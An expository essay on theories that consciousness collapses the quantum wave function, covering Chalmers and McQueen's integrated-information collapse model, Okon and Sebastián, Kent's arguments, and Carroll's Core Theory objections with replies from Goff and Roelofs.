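Physicists call such a combination a superposition. Under the Born rule, the square of each number gives the chance of that result, so here the chances are 64 per cent for up and 36 per cent for down. The numbers represent more than ignorance about the electron, because experimenters can bring the two parts of a superposition back together and find a pattern that neither part would produce alone. By 2019 they had detected this effect, called interference, in molecules of about 2,000 atoms.

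Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Most of the time it changes smoothly and predictably, following the Schrödinger equation. When someone measures an electron's spin, the state jumps to up or down at random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This jump is called collapse.

The theory does not specify what counts as a measurement. A measuring device consists of atoms, and if the Schrödinger equation applies to them as it does to the electron, the device will end up in a superposition too:

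0.8 · (up, device shows up) + 0.6 · (down, device shows down)

If a woman then reads the device, the equation puts her into a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down". Nobody has reported being in such a state. The obvious conclusion is that the state collapses somewhere between the electron and her report, but the equation does not specify where.

### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that the collapse happens when the result reaches a conscious mind. He imagined asking a friend about a measurement the friend had made. According to the Schrödinger equation, the friend is in a superposition until Wigner asks. Wigner found this absurd, because it implied that his friend had been "in a state of suspended animation" before answering. He concluded that the equation cannot hold for conscious beings.

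Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, give several reasons to take seriously the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function. The idea keeps both standard rules of quantum mechanics and specifies what a measurement is. It also gives experience a causal role, because collapse looks like a gap in causal closure that experience could fill.

Wigner also made the stronger claim that nobody could state the laws of quantum mechanics consistently without mentioning consciousness. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) offers de Broglie-Bohm theory, in which Brownstein looked for the effects of experience, as a counterexample. In that theory the wave never collapses. The particles in a measuring device always have definite positions, so its pointer shows one result whether or not anyone looks,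 and physicists can ignore the parts of the wave that correspond to other results. Chalmers and McQueen accept that no one has to give consciousness a role, but they reply that every interpretation of quantum mechanics has rivals, so the existence of rivals is no reason to reject one that does.

Chalmers and McQueen also have to specify what collapses. The physicist Henry Stapp held that consciousness collapses whatever property a person is observing, so he had to add a further process to determine which property that is. Chalmers and McQueen suppose instead that experience resists superposition. The electron's superposition spreads to the device, then to the woman's eye and brain, and would put her into two experiences at once, but her experience settles into one of them. Her brain, the device and the electron settle with it because their states are entangled with it.

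### Why a mind that never superposes would freeze

This idea fails in its simplest precise form, in which experience can never be in a superposition, even for an instant. A simple system illustrates why.

Suppose an electron starts with its spin up and a magnetic field turns it steadily, so that after one second it is certain to be down. Halfway through, it is in an equal superposition of the two. Now suppose that someone checks it at regular intervals. If they make N checks in the second, the chance of finding it still up at the first check is cos²(90°/N). If they do find it up, the state has collapsed back to exactly up, and the turning has to start again. The chance of finding it up at every check is therefore

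P = (cos²(90°/N))ᴺ

With one check at the end, P is 0. With 10 checks, each has a 0.976 chance of finding the spin up, and P is 0.78. With 100 checks, P is 0.98. The more often someone checks, the less likely the spin is to change, and if they could check continuously, it would never change. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible.

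A law that kept experience out of superpositions would have the same effect as continuously measuring it. Under the Schrödinger equation, a brain can change from the state for one experience to the state for another only by passing through superpositions of the two, which the law would forbid. Someone who fell asleep could therefore never wake up, and if there was no consciousness in the early universe, there would be none now.

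Chalmers and McQueen conclude that experiences must be able to enter superpositions, but that these are unstable. They must collapse slowly enough for people to be able to wake up, but quickly enough that people don't notice. Calculating the collapse rate requires a mathematical theory of which systems are conscious and how their experiences differ. Such a theory would also address an earlier objection by the philosopher David Albert, that "conscious" is too vague a word to use in a law of physics.

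### What phi measures

Chalmers and McQueen used integrated information theory without endorsing it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and its central quantity, phi (Φ), is supposed to measure how conscious a system is.

Tononi motivates integrated information theory with two comparisons. A light sensor can only tell light from dark, whereas a person who sees a light also rules out countless other scenes. A camera with a million such sensors has more than enough possible states (2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), but each sensor works independently. If the camera's chip were cut into a million pieces, the pieces would still register everything the whole did. Tononi thinks consciousness requires both a large range of possible states and parts that depend on one another.

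To calculate phi, one describes a system as a network of units, with a set of possible states for each unit and rules for how the units affect one another. The network's present state limits what its past could have been and what its future can be. One then cuts the network in two by replacing the connections between the parts with random noise, and works out how much of this information about the past and future is lost. Phi is the smallest loss from any possible cut, so it is zero if some cut loses nothing. According to the theory, a system is conscious only if its phi is higher than that of any system inside it and any larger system it belongs to.

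The simplest system with a phi above zero consists of two units, A and B, that swap states at every step. If A is on now, B will be on next. If noise replaces the signal from B to A, B will still be on next, but A is equally likely to be on or off, so cutting that connection loses information. In the 2014 version of the theory, this pair has a phi of 1. Two units that don't interact have a phi of 0.

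The theory also describes what an experience is like, with a mathematical structure that Chalmers and McQueen call a Q-shape. The Q-shape records what each part of the network, taken by itself, implies about the past and future of the whole. Two systems can have the same phi but different Q-shapes, just as two boxes can have the same volume but different shapes.

Tononi derives all this from features of experience he considers self-evident, such as its unity, and not from experiments. Nobody can calculate phi for a brain, though rough substitutes for it tend to rise and fall with how conscious people are. In 2025 *Nature* published a test that supporters of integrated information theory and of its main rival, a descendant of Baars's workspace theory, had helped to design. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. The results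 agreed with some predictions of each theory and contradicted others. Integrated information theory's main failed prediction was that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was shown.

### Collapse that depends on phi alone

The mathematics of gradual collapse already existed. From the 1970s the physicist Philip Pearle and others had added a random term to the Schrödinger equation that makes large objects settle quickly into one place, with no mention of minds. Pearle compared the process to a game between two gamblers, one with 60 dollars and one with 40, who bet a dollar at a time on coin tosses until one of them has everything. The gambler who starts with 60 dollars wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the parts of a superposition gain and lose weight at random until one is left, and the Born rule gives each part's chance of being the one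 left.

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, put phi into this equation in place of position. Suppose the two parts of a superposition have phi values a and b. Once one of them starts to win, the weight of the other shrinks roughly in proportion to

e^(−2λt(a − b)²)

where t is time and λ is a constant that sets the strength of the effect. If the difference in phi doubles, the collapse goes four times as fast. An electron passing through an empty laboratory involves no difference in phi, so it stays in its superposition until someone looks. Okon and Sebastián hold that the values of λ that work for the usual collapse models would also avoid the Zeno effect here.

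Okon and Sebastián's model does not require dualism. They treat phi as a physical property of a system, like its energy, so an identity theorist could accept everything they propose. In an earlier model, from 2015, the physicists Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin let phi set the speed of a collapse that affected only position. Okon and Sebastián objected that this requires phi always to have a definite value, unlike any other quantum property.

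The formula has a problem when a and b are equal, because the exponent is then zero and nothing collapses. Chalmers and McQueen describe a person in a dark room with a screen in a superposition of blue and green. If seeing blue and seeing green involve the same phi, the person will stay in a superposition of both experiences indefinitely. Okon and Sebastián had answered a similar objection by pointing out that each measurement result also leaves many other traces in the surroundings, which affect the observer's brain and make the two phi values very unlikely to be exactly equal.

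Kent's *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) also defended the use of phi alone, for a different reason. Real brains are too messy for two experiences to keep the same phi for long. Blue and green light won't excite exactly the same number of cells in the eye, and their signals won't follow matching paths through the brain. The two colors may also prompt different associations, which come and go. Even a small difference in phi might be enough to cause collapse, as in some theories in which gravity causes collapse, where superpositions collapse even when no instrument could tell their gravitational fields apart.

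Kent admits that an engineer might build a more regular system. But a network with one part for blue and an identical part for green would not be a counterexample, because integrated information theory assigns the same experience to networks with the same structure. Other networks could have different experiences and exactly equal phi, and Kent suggests that a lasting superposition of these might have no experience. If something like that happened briefly to a person, it would leave no memory.

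Kent's argument shows that equal phi values are not a fatal problem in the case of people. It does less to answer another of Chalmers and McQueen's objections, that if phi alone drives collapse, only the amount of consciousness would affect anything. An ache and a pleasure with the same phi would then have the same influence, but the woman whose arm ached thought she moved because of how the ache felt.

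### Collapse that depends on the whole experience

Chalmers and McQueen therefore let the speed of collapse depend on the difference between Q-shapes. A superposition of seeing blue and seeing green then collapses even if the phi values are equal, and it collapses faster the more the two experiences differ. On a physicalist reading, the Q-shape is a physical property and is the structure of the experience. On a dualist reading, one law connects the physical Q-shape with an experience of the same structure, and another makes the experience resist superposition, so the physical state must collapse too. Chalmers and McQueen thus give an equation for the effect of experience on matter.

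But experience has very limited power in this model. The woman's experience causes one outcome to occur, but the Born rule still sets the chances of each. Chalmers and McQueen accept that collapse could happen in the same way in a physical world without experience, and that everyone in it would act and talk as we do. They answer that experience would still be the actual cause in our world. That may be enough to escape epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't address James's argument, because feelings still don't steer anyone towards what is good for them. Experience could do so if it changed the odds in favour of intelligent choices, a possibility that Chalmers and McQueen mention but don't find attractive.

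They also have to allow that people are often in slight superpositions of experiences, which Wigner had called absurd. They suggest that such a state might combine the two experiences in a way nobody can notice, because noticing would make it collapse. It would differ from double vision, which is one definite experience that a person can report. They consider these superpositions a significant drawback of the view.

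### What a quantum computer could test

If experience causes collapse, interference should disappear when a conscious system is involved. In principle, an experimenter could test this by isolating a person completely, putting them into a superposition of two experiences, and checking whether the two parts interfere. Nobody knows how to do this with a person, but according to integrated information theory, even a pair of units that swap states is slightly conscious, and a quantum computer could contain such a pair.

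In one state, A is on and B is off. In the other, both are off. The two states have the same phi but different Q-shapes, because A being on means that B will be on next, and A being off means that B will be off next. Chalmers and McQueen call a superposition of these states "Schrödinger's dyad". If it collapses quickly even when isolated, that would support their model. If it keeps showing interference, as standard quantum mechanics predicts, then either integrated information theory or the idea of rapid collapse by consciousness is wrong. In 2016 experimenters built a quantum circuit that swaps two units while in a superposition, but it lacks the two-way feedback needed for a phi above zero, so it doesn't settle the question.

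Chalmers and McQueen expect the simple version to fail, because they think it would be foolhardy to bet that quantum computers won't reach larger and larger superpositions. They could then say that only systems above some threshold of phi are conscious, suppose that collapse is slower, or use another theory of consciousness. Each change would make the model harder to refute. They argue that such changes have limits, because collapse that is too slow would leave people in large superpositions. Collapse would also produce a little heat, and physicists have proposed looking for the heat from ordinary collapse models in a German cave that stays at 9 °C all year.

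If particles have experiences, and experience collapses rapidly whenever it enters a superposition, then particles should never interfere. Experiments show that they do, as do molecules of 2,000 atoms. A panpsychist who thinks consciousness causes collapse therefore has to say that collapse is very slow for particles and much faster for people, and explain how particles' experiences combine into a person's.

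An experience and the brain state that accompanies it would always occur together, so no experiment could show which of them causes the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen prefer to say the experience does, because they think a basic law should involve a basic property. Someone who doesn't already think experience is basic has no reason to agree.

### The cost of tracking an experience

In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) work out the two-unit case in detail. They describe a circuit for it and suggest building it from two photons that swap states as they travel around a loop of optical cable.

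They then asked how many terms a collapse equation needs if the speed of collapse is to depend only on how different two experiences are. Each collapse term assigns a number to each experience, and the speed depends on how far apart the numbers are. One term is not enough for three experiences that are all equally different from one another. No three different numbers are equally far apart, so at least one pair would collapse at the wrong speed. With two terms, each experience has two numbers, like a point on a map, and three points on a map can be equally far apart. Four equally different experiences would need three terms, and so on.

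The number of terms grows very quickly with the size of the system. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, a system of n units needs 2²ⁿ⁺¹ · (2ⁿ − 1) terms, which is 96 for two units and more than two billion for ten. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons. The latest version of integrated information theory does not help. It assigns the same experience to all four states of the pair, so Schrödinger's dyad would no longer be a superposition of different experiences. For larger systems, it describes an experience partly by relations among its components, and one system of five units has more than 13,000 relations. McQueen and colleagues expect the same difficulty for any theory that distinguishes experiences by how a brain is organised as well as by what it is doing at a given moment.

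The number of terms may matter less than it seems. Pearle's equation has a term for every point in space, and nobody thinks that makes it complicated, because one short rule generates them all. Chalmers and McQueen also define their terms by a single formula, but applying it requires analysing a system's whole causal structure, whereas Pearle's rule requires only knowing how much mass is where. The result therefore does weaken the claim that the theory would be easy to test on small systems.

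### Kent's case for new laws

Adrian Kent, the physicist who defended phi, makes a more general case in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*. Besides James's argument, he counts the arguments for panpsychism and dualism as reasons to expect undiscovered laws of motion connected with consciousness. Arguments that consciousness is epiphenomenal or an illusion are reasons to doubt that such laws exist. Since every position has serious problems, he thinks people should spread their confidence across several.

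He puts his credence in new laws connected with consciousness at 0.2, and his credence that such laws exist and would allow an effective consciousness meter at 0.15. He therefore thinks a meter is about 75 per cent likely if such laws exist. That makes sense, because if experience changes how matter moves, instruments can detect the change. A meter would be much harder to justify on Chalmers's original view, in which experience has no effects.

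Kent's figures are one physicist's considered judgement, and he expects many readers to find them high. He also overstates the support he gets from arguments for panpsychism. These arguments support new laws of motion only if the panpsychist thinks that experience changes how particles move, and most Russellian panpsychists deny this.

No experiment has found a departure from quantum mechanics that depends on consciousness. Kent suggests that researchers could look for one by searching the output of quantum computers for anomalies, testing collapse models that involve consciousness, or experimenting on living organisms. They could also repeat the experiments that compare measurements on widely separated entangled particles, with a person watching the result directly at each end. Chalmers and McQueen borrowed their mathematics from ordinary collapse models of Pearle's kind. Experiments have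 ruled out so much of the range in which these models could work that Kent now thinks them very likely wrong. He doubts that they point in the right direction, though he thinks they should encourage physicists to explore further.

### Carroll's argument

Sean Carroll thinks physicists already know enough to be sceptical of all such proposals. His argument in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) concerns the Core Theory, which combines the standard theory of particles and forces with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak. The Core Theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, and physicists don't consider it final. But according to Frank Wilczek's *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), researchers have tested it far more accurately, and in far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires.

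A theory of this kind applies only up to a certain energy. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for particles that exchange up to about 10¹¹ electron volts when they interact. The chemical reactions in a brain involve less than 10² electron volts. The energies in a brain could make the theory fail only if physicists had overestimated its limit by a factor of a billion. Carroll sets out this part of the argument at greater length in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*.

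New particles or forces are no easier to fit in. Any force strong enough to affect what neurons do would act on the electrons and nuclei in them, and would already have shown up when physicists collided electrons and nuclei. Carroll considers the idea that electrons have mental states as well as spins. The rate at which electrons scatter depends on how many states they can be in, and the measured rates match two spin states. If every electron could also be happy or sad, the rates would be noticeably different. If all electrons were always happy, the rates would stay the same, but their happiness would have no effect on anything.

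Carroll grants that the data do not strictly rule out the Core Theory failing in something as complicated as a brain, because experimenters collide only a few particles at a time. He finds this implausible because, in the Core Theory, what an electron does depends only on the fields at its location, not on whether it belongs to a rock or a person. A brain is also nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. It contains less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes, if each cube is as wide as the length that physicists associate with an electron.

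Carroll asks anyone who proposes a change to the laws of physics to write it down and show how it fits with the conservation of energy and existing experiments. For instance, if an electron's mass depended on someone's state of mind, the energy to change it would have to come from somewhere. He does not claim to have proved that the laws never change.

### Replies that change the physics

Carroll's point about energies bears mainly on the Schrödinger equation and on undiscovered forces. Collapse theorists can accept it, since they add no force and propose a law that matters only for complex systems, a possibility Carroll concedes experiments have not ruled out. He sets aside the idea that consciousness causes collapse and considers instead the idea that experience changes the odds of quantum events, which would let feelings influence behaviour. He calls this idea "a wild modification of conventional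 physics", though a possible one.

Chalmers and McQueen have met part of Carroll's demand by writing down an equation. But it applies only to simplified networks, and they have not shown that it fits with relativity, a problem for collapse models in general. Their law would also depend on the organisation of a whole system, and so depart from the local behaviour of fields that Carroll regards as the theory's most basic principle. Smart would have recognised it as a basic law about something very complicated, which he thought would be unlike any known law.

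Goff defends another possibility in *Putting Consciousness First*, his reply to critics including Carroll. The Core Theory may completely describe what particles do by themselves, but a conscious brain may have further powers that also help determine what happens. Someone who knew the state of every particle in Goff's brain and calculated from the Core Theory alone would then get some of the particles' later positions wrong. Goff says that this adds to the theory without modifying it. But if the particles don't move as the equation predicts, it is hard to see why that distinction should matter to Carroll.

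Goff's better point is that nobody has checked whether new causes operate in the brain. A single element of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons, and neuroscientists know little about how cells carry out the brain's larger functions. He thinks neuroscientists are more likely than physicists to find such causes, if any exist. In the same volume of essays, the physicists Marina Cortês and Lee Smolin, with Clelia Verde, did what Carroll asks and proposed a change to physics that gives consciousness a role. Goff welcomes their proposal but wants more detail on its consequences for the brain.

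### Replies that change no equation

Carroll also argues against people who leave the equations unchanged. If mental properties make no difference to how anything moves, he says, they don't help explain why people talk about their experiences. He also reverses the zombie argument. It seems conceivable that experience is wholly physical, and if whatever is conceivable is possible, then physical activity by itself could amount to experience. But in that case a physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious too, so zombies would be impossible. Carroll admits that this is unlikely to persuade anyone who already finds zombies conceivable. It does show that both sides can appeal to conceivability, and that a dualist needs a reason to trust one intuition over the other.

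Clark (2021), in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism*, objects to Carroll's view that talk of experience is a useful way of describing people. Clark argues that this explains how we come to have separate vocabularies for physics and experience, but not how experience arises. A chemist can explain why nothing sticks to a frying pan by the behavior of its surface molecules, but on Clark's account Carroll has no comparable explanation for the experience of red. Like Carroll, Clark sees no evidence of experience in particles and does not want to change the physics.

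Carroll had written that panpsychists compare consciousness with electric charge. Goff's main reply, the Russellian one, is that charge, like mass, is itself a form of consciousness. He compares physicists to people who play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Roelofs (2021), in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, says that panpsychists interpret the physical picture and add nothing to it. Simpson (2024) gives Carroll a similar answer in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*. He thinks the universe as a whole has mental properties and aims that explain its laws without altering them.

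None of Carroll's evidence counts against this view, because Russellian monists predict the same observations as he does. For the same reason, no collider, quantum computer or brain scan could support it, and Howell's question of whether charge would behave differently if it felt different still stands. Roelofs accepts that the view and materialism agree about every observation people can share, but he argues that if panpsychism gives us reason to expect experience and materialism doesn't, each person who notices that they are conscious has evidence for panpsychism. Carroll would answer that a zombie Roelofs would report the same evidence in the same words.
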